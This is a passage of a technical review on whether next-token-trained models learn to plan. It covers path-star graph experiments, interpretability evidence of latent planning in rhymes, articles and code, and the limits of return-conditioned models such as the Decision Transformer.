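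Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, insert extra tokens into the training text and train the model to predict, at each one, a token some distance ahead. The ordinary tokens cannot attend to the extra ones, so the model can run without them after training. GPT-2 large learned to solve several sizes of path-star graph this way. Gerontopoulos and colleagues consider fully teacherless training unsuitable for general text generation, partly because it requires the model to produce its answer in parallel.

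Another approach trains the model to predict its own activations. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small network that takes the transformer's final activations at one position and the true next token, and predicts the final activations at the next position. This encourages the transformer to include information in its current activations that it will need later. With the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, the method solved close to 100 percent of $G(2,10)$, $G(5,5)$ and $G(7,7)$. A competing method that reads sequences from both ends began to fail on $G(7,7)$. Teoh and colleagues set the number of steps predicted in training to cover the whole path from start to goal, which requires knowing the path length in advance.

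*Thinking into the Future*, which Bachmann co-wrote, proposes giving the model extra computation before it answers. The transformer feeds its final activations back in as additional inputs for several steps, and training compares each step's output with the true token at the corresponding distance. The method was not designed around path-star and was tested mainly on other puzzles. In Sudoku, for example, the first blank might seem to allow either 1 or 3 until the solver notices that a later blank can only be 3. With this training, a two-layer transformer's accuracy rose from 78.0 to 93.5 percent on small Sudoku puzzles and from 12.5 to 35.5 percent on full-size ones. With ordinary training, even a 32-layer transformer reached only 80.0 percent on the small puzzles.

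Another approach rearranges the data and leaves the model and the loss almost unchanged. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy a later part of the path and insert it between two special markers before the first difficult node. In the example, the answer might become 7, [5], 12, 5, 8. Half of the training examples stay in their original form. With this data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved $G(2,5)$, $G(5,5)$ and $G(20,5)$ completely, even when it wrote the path without a subgoal. On $G(2,10)$ it remained at 50 percent when it answered directly, but reached 91 percent when it first wrote a subgoal of its own.

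These methods differ in what the model predicts and what it sees, but all of them learn from recorded sequences.

| Method | What changes in training | Does the model's own output become an input? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed path | The answer runs from goal to start | No |
| Teacherless training | Blanks replace the true answer in the input | No |
| Varied goals or path lengths | The data include easier cases | No |
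| Copied subgoals | Part of the path appears early | No |
| Multi-token and token-order prediction | The model also predicts later tokens | No |
| Next-latent prediction | The model also predicts its next activations | Only within the small added network |
| Latent lookahead | The model computes several extra steps before answering | Its activations do, but not its chosen tokens |

Latent lookahead comes closest to a closed loop, since the network's own activations become inputs. But the network never has to continue from a wrong node it chose, and the target is always the recorded answer. So a model can learn to plan in the path-star task without closed-loop training, but it needs a training signal that rewards working out the later nodes in advance.

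### Whether the failure matters beyond graphs

Path-star is an artificial task, and some of its artificial features make it hard. Its node labels are random, so a model can't tell from the labels alone that node 12 belongs with node 8. The first choice earns no partial credit, and the rest of the path is trivial once it is made. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the failure may not carry over to ordinary text.

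Larger models do better on some of the graphs. Thankaraj and colleagues found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned with plain next-token prediction, solved $G(2,5)$ and $G(5,5)$ completely, while the 1-billion-parameter model had stayed at chance on both. The larger model still failed on harder graphs, getting only 5 percent on $G(20,5)$ and 50 percent on $G(2,10)$. The experiment does not show whether size itself helped or whether pretraining had taught the larger model something useful about following links.

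A common reply is that a model can write out its intermediate steps. If it writes 8, 5, 12 before giving the path, every step is a lookup, just as in the reversed task. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this, but note that someone has to supply training data in which the steps come first. That is feasible for arithmetic but harder for a novel, since published books rarely include the author's outline. A model also may not find the right steps on its own. Frydenlund let models list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. Listing them backward from the goal would have made the task easy, but the models did not learn to do this. Reinforcement learning might find useful steps by trial and error, but that would be closed-loop training.

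Ordinary text also contains hints about what comes later. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob suddenly turns against his friend Alex, and later reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. They conjecture that a teacher-forced model would learn to predict the explanation from the betrayal it has already read, without learning to plan the betrayal around the explanation. It would write arbitrary twists and make up explanations for them afterward. But a real author might have Bob hesitate before striking, or miss an easy shot. A model that gave some probability to Bob being a double agent would predict these details slightly better, so training would reward even a partial guess about the ending. Stories also contain many shorter dependencies, such as a question and its answer on the same page, which might prepare a model for longer ones as Frydenlund's varied goals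 did.

Hints also have the opposite effect, because once Bob's hesitation is in the text, a model can more easily predict the later explanation without planning. How much a corpus rewards planning therefore depends on whether the hints themselves are predictable enough to learn from, which none of these experiments measured.

The evidence from stories is mixed. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on short children's stories with later sentences copied to earlier positions, and asked GPT-4 to compare its stories with those of an ordinary model. GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories 76.5 percent of the time when that model was given a sentence to work toward and the ordinary model was given example prompts. When both models wrote freely, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories only 40.4 percent of the time. The training made the model better at reaching an ending it was given, but there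 was no sign that it planned better endings of its own.

Failures like the one on the path-star task also appear in other structured tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. Addition requires mild lookahead because carrying makes the leading digit depend on the digits to its right, but the transformer could still learn it with ordinary training.

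Countdown, a number puzzle, shows more clearly how a model fails to look ahead. For example, the model must combine 90, 8, 20 and 50 to reach 24, which it can do by writing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, models trained with next-token prediction solved 33.1 percent of the puzzles, and those trained with next-latent prediction solved up to 58.7 percent. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation. The models had apparently used up their numbers on a combination that could not reach the target, then written a false equation that ended in the target. Training models to predict eight further tokens raised accuracy to 57.3 percent, almost as much as next-latent prediction did.

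The same methods make much less difference on general language tests. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 58.8 to 59.2 percent. Zuhri and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved on seven of nine standard tests with token-order prediction. Its largest gain was on trivia questions, from 24.3 to 30.9 percent, while its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 21.7 to 20.4 percent. Trivia depends mostly on stored facts, so the gain there is poor evidence that ordinary training had left the model weak at planning. *Thinking into the Future* reports mixed results from adding latent lookahead to existing language models, which seemed to have trouble learning it.

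Outside planning, there is stronger evidence that next-token training can miss a dependency that runs against the order of the text. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial key-value pairs. After next-token training, a model could always give the value for a key but never the key for a value. A model trained to predict any part of a sequence from any other part could do both perfectly. The task tests recall and requires no chain of hidden steps, but the failure has a similar cause: the model was never trained to make the missing prediction.

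For ordinary text, the path-star result is therefore best read as evidence that next-token training can fail on particular decisions, rather than as a general limit. It is most likely to fail to teach lookahead when the first step depends on a long hidden calculation, the later steps are easy once the first is known, and the data contain few hints or simpler cases to learn from. The average loss can still be low, because the decisions that require planning are rare among thousands of easy tokens.

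## Planning found inside language models

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article has to be "an" because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. Choosing the article is therefore a small lookahead task, similar to the first step on a path-star graph, but the hidden calculation is much shorter and ordinary text contains many examples. If next-token prediction produces planning anywhere, it should do so in cases like this.

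Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use such sentences to study latent planning, which is planning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. By their definition, an internal representation must cause the model both to produce a specific later word or concept (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a representation of "accountant" would have to cause the model to write "accountant", and to write "an" first.

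The second condition separates planning from early retrieval. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whichever city was the capital, so the representation doesn't help the model choose that word.

Researchers look for such representations in three main ways. In probing, they train a small readout to predict a future word from a model's activations. In activation patching, they replace the activations at one position with those from a run on a different text and check whether the output changes to match that text. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations, or strengthen or weaken one already there, to change the output in a particular way.

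A successful probe is weak evidence of planning, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen found a likely example of this when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt was fairly good at predicting which of four animals would appear. They patched in activations at every layer from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output switched to that animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal. In "a small, curious fox", for example, the adjectives would suit many animals.

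### Choosing an article before its noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of occupations and objects. The correct article was "an" in 105 cases. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and the other two scored in between.

The smaller models failed even though they had the necessary knowledge. In a similar task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them left, and has to continue from "Now there". Small models gave the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but its result did not affect their choice of verb.

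Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the model using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as a large set of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each tends to respond to a single concept. They found that features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where it had been wrong, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", so the features seem to matter mainly when the model has to override its default.

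A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect on "an" became much weaker, so a large part of it must pass through later features, such as those that promote a particular article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1", where they found a similar mechanism.

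Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed on "an" than when they succeeded.

The ability varied by language. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model recognized more than 60 percent of the cases that needed "la", and few planning features were active. In Chinese, the measure word that follows a number depends on the noun, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. In a test of ten sentences, swapping the features for the planned noun produced the expected measure word about 20 percent of the time in the smallest model and 52 percent in the best.

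Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common and matter most to the loss. This is some evidence against models learning the kind of general search procedure that the diversity argument predicts, at least in models of this size.

### Writing toward a rhyme

The best-known case of planning over a longer distance comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

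Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model described the hunger as "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These results meet both conditions for latent planning.

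It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

Two candidates were active at once, but the experiments do not show that the model had learned even a basic form of search, such as working out a line for each ending and comparing the results. It could simply have assigned both words a high probability.

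Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker planning when they gave Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of the couplets with a rhyme. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and the words in the middle of the second line changed too.

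To test whether the changed words helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one. They then steered the model toward the new rhyme as it completed each line. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

Some couplets did show planning over a few words, with a feature for "night" active before the model wrote "in the night". Even in the largest model, though, boosting such features in ordinary story openings led to a coherent continuation that contained the feature's word and prepared for it only about 10 percent of the time.

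Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report stronger planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their steering method does not need a transcoder. To move a couplet from rhyme $A$ to rhyme $B$, they add

$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar x_B-\bar x_A)$$

to the activations at a single position near the end of the first line, where $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$ are the average activations at that position in 85 lines with each rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

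Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model complete what remained. If the model had been writing toward "light", the words "Soaring above bathed in a golden" should lead to "light" even without the first line. In every model, the new last word rhymed as intended more often than expected by chance. In most models, lines written under steering did about as well on this test as lines written without it.

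The difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, so the steering could have supplied the rhyme regardless of the other words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, and the steering with it, so only the words of the second line could help. That makes their test more sensitive, but words such as "light" and "night" share a topic as well as a sound, and the steering may carry some of both. A line about light could then tend to end in "light" even if the model had not planned the last word.

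This objection is weaker against their experiment on the articles "a" and "an". They asked questions that suggested one noun, such as "eye", and steered the models toward another, such as "heart". In all 23 models, "an" became less common and "a" more common. An article has no topic of its own, so the upcoming noun must have influenced it.

### Information at the line break that most models ignore

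In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished the information a probe can read from the information a model uses. They found that the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break. A probe there could often predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. In general text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

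Ma and Rui then used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other at a single position. The table shows the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at that position.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
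|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the information at the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, components that copy information between positions, accounted for about 90 percent of the effect at the line break. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is far too large to be due to chance.

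The other models apparently look back at "fright" when they need a rhyme. They may still plan, because Maar and colleagues changed the middle of a line by steering at that same word. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment shows where the rhyme information acts, but not whether it shapes the words before the rhyme.

### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning only if it points to a later token. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

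By this standard, Gemma-2-2B did not plan when it answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" had no effect until the model reached the last word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. A model can rhyme by picking the last word when it gets there, so producing a rhyme is not evidence of planning.

They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the rest did not fit clearly into either group. One task asked for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers:

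$$T(n)=\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

A feature for the "2" in $(n+2)$ was already influencing the model when it wrote the opening bracket of the formula. Suppressing that feature made the model write a recursive function instead, which gave wrong answers.

The pretrained base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The comparison favors the tuned version because Nainani and colleagues chose tasks that it could solve, but that does not explain why the base version failed only on planned tasks.

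On the tetrahedral task, the base version had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign was enough to make it answer correctly. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This seems right for the cases they traced, but those cases are few and come from one small model.

### Why a model computes a later word early

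A model might represent a coming word because doing so helps a later prediction (pre-caching) or because it already helps the current one (breadcrumbs). When Wu and colleagues blocked the gradients from later losses in GPT-2, they found that these representations were mostly breadcrumbs.

A model can learn to plan without pre-caching. At the word "is", working out "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an". Training would reward that calculation even if every later loss were blocked, and "accountant" could then serve as a breadcrumb that helps with the following prediction. In the carrot poem, by contrast, knowing at the line break that the line will end in "rabbit" barely helps to predict the next token, "His", so a "rabbit" feature there is more likely to come from pre-caching. This may be one reason planning the choice between "a" and "an" seems easier to learn than planning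 a whole line.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy an ordinary network gives up on the next token to help predict later ones. They trained a second GPT-2 to predict only the next token, while letting it read the ordinary network's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so the ordinary network gave up very little accuracy.

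When a network can do well on a task only by pre-caching, however, training can produce pre-caching even if the result is rarely needed. In one version of the artificial task, the network had to output the sum of the ten previous sines at only 1 percent of positions. Each sine therefore had about a 90 percent chance of never being used, but ordinary networks still learned to compute it in advance.

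The finding that pre-caching matters more in larger models is less certain. The networks in that experiment started from ordinary pretrained versions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard it was for them to adapt to training without the later losses.

### What the evidence shows about prediction alone

Instruction-tuned models have had further training on supervised examples and often reinforcement learning, so it matters which version each study used.

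| Study | Models | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, but with some tests of base versions |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Both versions, except for Qwen3 32B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Both versions |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Not stated, though Qwen3 32B has no open base version |
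| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, up to 2.8B | No |

Maar and colleagues provide the best evidence about prediction alone, because steering changed both articles and rhymes in base models. Even Gemma3 27B's use of the line break appeared in both the base and tuned versions. The tuned versions generally rhymed better and showed stronger planning, but the comparison does not establish whether supervised examples or reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

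Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the models. The base versions were slightly better at choosing "an", but only the tuned versions became reliable at choosing "is" for a single remaining animal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because the article task resembles pretraining text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes. They tested the base versions' behavior but not their internal features, so the base versions may not use the same features as the tuned ones.

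Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan. When the text continues with "an accountant", training supplies "an" even if the model fails to predict it. A model that had to continue from its own "a" would have an article that does not fit "accountant". They therefore expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to favor planning more strongly. None of these experiments tests that idea, since none compares the two kinds of training with everything else held equal.

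Next-token prediction alone can teach a model to choose an article that fits an upcoming noun, and probably to write part of a line so that it leads to a rhyme. But the clearest case of planning across a whole line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had training beyond next-token prediction.

### Inference about text and the pursuit of a goal

A skeptic could say that a model choosing a rhyme is only making an inference about text. The person who wrote "grab it" probably had a rhyme in mind, and a good predictor infers the likely ending just as it infers what language the poem is in. On this view, the model is guessing the poet's goal without having that goal itself.

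The laws of probability show how close the two are. If $w$ is the last word of the line, the probability of the next token is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_w P(w\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t},w)$$

Suppose a line beginning "His hunger was" will end in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. If the next word is "like" in half of the lines ending in "rabbit" and 5 percent of those ending in "habit", the probability of "like" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.32. Ruling out "rabbit" would reduce it to 0.05.

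Any predictor with the right probabilities satisfies this equation, even one that has memorized the answer and never represents the last word in advance. The interventions on Claude show that it does represent possible last words and uses them to choose earlier ones. Even if this is also inference, it is planning in the sense of working out a later step before choosing the present one.

The skeptic is right, though, that the experiments do not show a preference for one outcome over another. The weights in the equation depend on how likely each ending is, not how good it is. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude used "habit" instead. Inference alone would lead to the same result, because "habit" was also a likely ending, so the switch does not show that Claude was taking a second route to a goal.

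A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, but this does not rule out long-term goals. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, an online discussion between habryka and dxu, compares language models with brains, which can also do only a limited amount of computation in a short moment, yet people pursue goals for years. The comparison is not evidence that language models have such goals. A test would need an outcome that a model keeps working toward even when the text so far makes it unlikely. Rhyming couplets don't meet this requirement, because the text makes a rhyme likely from the start.

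## Asking a sequence model for high reward

A model that predicts recorded behavior normally reproduces its typical patterns, including mistakes. Return conditioning tries to get better behavior from the same recordings. The model learns to predict actions from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would accompany it. This gives the model something like a goal, which can be a return that the recordings rarely reach.

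### The Decision Transformer

In the best-known version, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns each recording into a sequence that lists the return-to-go, state and action, in that order, for every step. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step onward. If a drive earned rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. These numbers aren't known during the drive, but they are easy to calculate from the finished recording.

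A transformer reads at most the last few dozen steps and predicts each action from the true items before it. This is teacher forcing with one extra input, so the training is open-loop. When the model acts, the user supplies the first return-to-go, for example 5. The model produces an action, the environment responds, and software subtracts the reward from the return-to-go. If the first action earns 2, the next return-to-go is 3.

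Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a perfect predictor would do with unlimited recordings. By Bayes' rule, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

where $g$ is the requested return and $\beta$ is the policy of whoever made the recordings. Suppose drivers turned left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent, and a high return followed 1 percent of left turns and 50 percent of right turns. A model asked for a high return would turn right about 85 percent of the time. It can therefore depart a long way from the habits in its data. But $P_\beta(g\mid s,a)$ measures how often the return followed the action in the recordings, which may differ from how good the action would be for the model.

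On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and behavior cloning averaged 47.7, where an expert scores 100. Much of this gain seems to come from ignoring bad recordings. When Chen and colleagues cloned only the best tenth of the data on a partly overlapping group of tasks, the clone scored 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. Return conditioning had a clearer advantage over this kind of cloning on Atari games with little data, probably because it could also learn from low-scoring play.

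### Prediction with and without search

The Trajectory Transformer, introduced by Janner, Li and Levine (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, learns by teacher forcing to predict states and rewards as well as actions. To choose an action, a separate program runs beam search. It uses the model to extend several partial plans, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and extends them again. The system then carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again from the new state. It scored 78.9 on the nine sets of robot recordings.

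This system plans, since it predicts the results of several courses of action and picks one. However, the search is hand-written and the network only has to predict well, so the system's success does not show that the network learned to search.

It is harder to say whether the Decision Transformer plans, because it produces an action directly and any working out of later steps would have to happen in its activations. Chen and colleagues tested it on a game in which a player passes through three rooms and wins at a door in the last, but only after picking up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 games of random play, the model won 94.6 percent of the time. Picking up the key need not involve planning, though. A model trained to imitate only the winning games did equally well, at 95.1 percent, because the player picks up the key in every winning game. The recordings already linked the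 early action to its consequence, so the network could copy the action without predicting that the key would be needed at the door.

Another reason for doubt is that the transformer itself may contribute little. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small network given only the current state and the desired return matches the Decision Transformer on most tasks in a robot benchmark.

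### When high returns come from luck

In a random environment, a high return can come from luck as well as good choices. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a player who has three options. The safe option always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other gamble never gives exactly 1. The players in the recorded data choose at random.

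Among recorded plays that earned 1, two-thirds used the safe option and one-third used the first gamble. A model asked for 1 chooses in the same proportions, so its average result is

$$\tfrac23(1)+\tfrac13(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

When a sequence model is asked for a reward of 1, the gamble's losses do not count against it, because none of those plays earned 1. More data would not help, as Paster and colleagues confirmed on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game where new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won about 60 percent of the time at best, and return conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them.

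Asking for a different reward sometimes solves the problem. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. The model always chooses the second action when asked for 1 and the first when asked for 0.99.

In another example, no requested return makes the model choose the good action reliably. Suppose the only possible returns are 0 for failure and 1 for success. The good action succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the recorded players chose it only 1 percent of the time. The bad action succeeds 1 percent of the time, and they chose it 99 percent of the time. The two actions are then equally common among the recorded successes, so a model asked for a return of 1 picks the bad one half the time.

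Paster and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not help predict how the environment responds. In the gambling game, a return of 1 does not meet this condition because it reveals that the gamble won. Their method, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups so that knowing the group does not help predict the environment's responses, then replaces each return with its group's average. Every play of the first gamble is then labeled −2.5, whether it won or lost, and a model asked for 1 chooses only the safe option. On the 2048 task, ESPER scored 0.81, against 0.57 for the Decision Transformer and 0.70 for an established offline reinforcement learning method. ESPER changes the number the model conditions on, but training remains open-loop.

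### Returns that few recordings reach

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when return conditioning is close to optimal. Let $f$ be the requested return, $J$ the average return the model achieves, and $H$ the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Then

$$f-J\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response at any step, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested return. If there are several possible starting points, $\alpha$ is the smallest such share among them, and $f$ is an average over them. The theorem assumes a perfect predictor and a target return that falls at each step by exactly the reward received. If nothing in the environment is random after the start and some recorded runs earned the best possible return, asking for that return gives the best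 policy.

With ten steps and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2 when a tenth of the runs earned the requested return. When only one run in 1,000 earned it, the bound is about 100, which is uninformative because no run can earn more than 10.

Rare successes are a problem even without randomness in the environment, because real datasets are finite. In another example, adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a player enters one of two rooms and then presses buttons. Each press of the correct button gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0.5 in room B, and one wrong press ends all rewards. Recorded players pressed the correct button one time in ten in room A and half the time in room B.

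A player who always presses the right button should choose room A. But earning at least 3 points takes three right presses in room A, a 1 in 1,000 chance, and six in room B, a 1 in 64 chance. Most recorded runs with 3 points or more therefore come from room B. Only totals too high to reach in room B would point to room A, and in a 20-step game fewer than one recording in ten billion has such a total.

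Dynamic programming avoids this by computing the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. It needs recordings of each button press, but not of a whole run in which every press is correct. Many offline reinforcement learning methods use it.

### Joining parts of different recordings

The best course of action may also combine parts of several recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose half of the recorded drives from a hotel reach a bridge and turn away, and the other half go somewhere else. Drives from a museum cross the same bridge and reach the station, which earns a reward of 1. Someone at the hotel could reach the station by driving to the bridge and taking the museum drivers' route from there.

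A model that starts at the hotel can't find this route in the usual way, even with unlimited data. No recorded drive from the hotel earned 1, so the data doesn't determine what the model should do when the target is 1. If the user sets the target to 0, the model drives to the bridge half the time, but the target is still 0 when it arrives, so it turns away. The Decision Transformer has a further disadvantage because it also reads the earlier steps. When those steps include the hotel, it has no recorded example of a successful drive to copy from the bridge onward.

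Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this difference in experiments with a simulated point moving in two dimensions. On the easier of two stitching tasks, a small network given only the current state did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The small network also failed when the researchers added recordings that led away from the goal.

Chen and colleagues had earlier reported some stitching. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a graph and had it find short paths to a goal. Of the paths it produced, 15.8 percent were new combinations of recorded segments. In this experiment, unlike their others, the model set its own target return at every node, favoring high ones. Such a model could switch its target from 0 to 1 at the bridge.

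*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) builds a method on a similar idea, conditioning the model at each step on the highest return that the data contain from the current state. In the bridge example, this would only partly help a model that ignores its history. Every drive from the hotel earned 0, so the model would still head for the bridge only half the time. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also aims to make stitching possible, by conditioning on estimated values. Both methods change the conditioning, but the model still learns from fixed recordings.

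Dynamic programming handles the bridge example by passing value between segments. The bridge is worth 1 because the station is one step away, so driving from the hotel to the bridge is worth 1 too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this ability as dynamic programming's advantage over purely return-conditioned imitation.

Dynamic programming has a large advantage in AntMaze, a benchmark in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 on five datasets, barely more than behavior cloning at 10.9, and it never reached the goal in the medium and large mazes. A method based on dynamic programming scored 63.2. Janner and colleagues used that method's value estimates to guide the Trajectory Transformer's beam search, and the combination scored 84.0. All of these systems learned from recordings alone.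 Open-loop training can therefore support strong planning when it is combined with search and good value estimates.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues describe another failure of return conditioning, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its current action as if the average agent in the training data would make its future moves. Unlike an auto-suggestive delusion, which is a mistake about a hidden fact, this is a mistake about who will make those moves.

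In their three-cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later cards are. A player who starts with a diamond and then plays any heart loses. The recorded players choose every card at random, so a player who starts with a diamond has a one in four chance of playing two more. The share of winners who started with a diamond is

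$$P(\diamondsuit\mid\text{win})=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac14}{\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\frac13$$

Random players start with a diamond half the time. Asking the model for a win makes it less likely than that to start with a diamond, even though a diamond is the best first card. If it does start with one, it goes on to play two more, because every recorded winner who started that way did, so it is certain to win. But it chooses its first card as if a diamond gave it a one in four chance of winning.

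A chess model could make the same mistake with a sacrifice that wins only if the next five moves are accurate. If most recorded players made errors after the sacrifice, a model asked for a win would tend to avoid it, even if it would have played all five moves correctly. Douglas and colleagues expect such models to be too cautious about any strategy that needs several good moves in a row.

The loss in the three-cards game also depends on luck. If starting with a heart always earned 0.5, only three diamonds would earn 1, and asking for 1 would produce perfect play. ESPER's relabeling could in principle also fix the problem in the original game. It would label each game with an average return, which is 1 for three diamonds and 0.5 for games that start with a heart, so asking for 1 would again select diamonds.

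Beam search only partly solves the problem. The Trajectory Transformer plans several of its own future steps, but it scores the end of each plan by a predicted return-to-go. As Janner and colleagues point out, this prediction reflects the policy that produced the recordings, so it estimates the return as if the recorded players took over after the planned steps.

### Retraining on successful games

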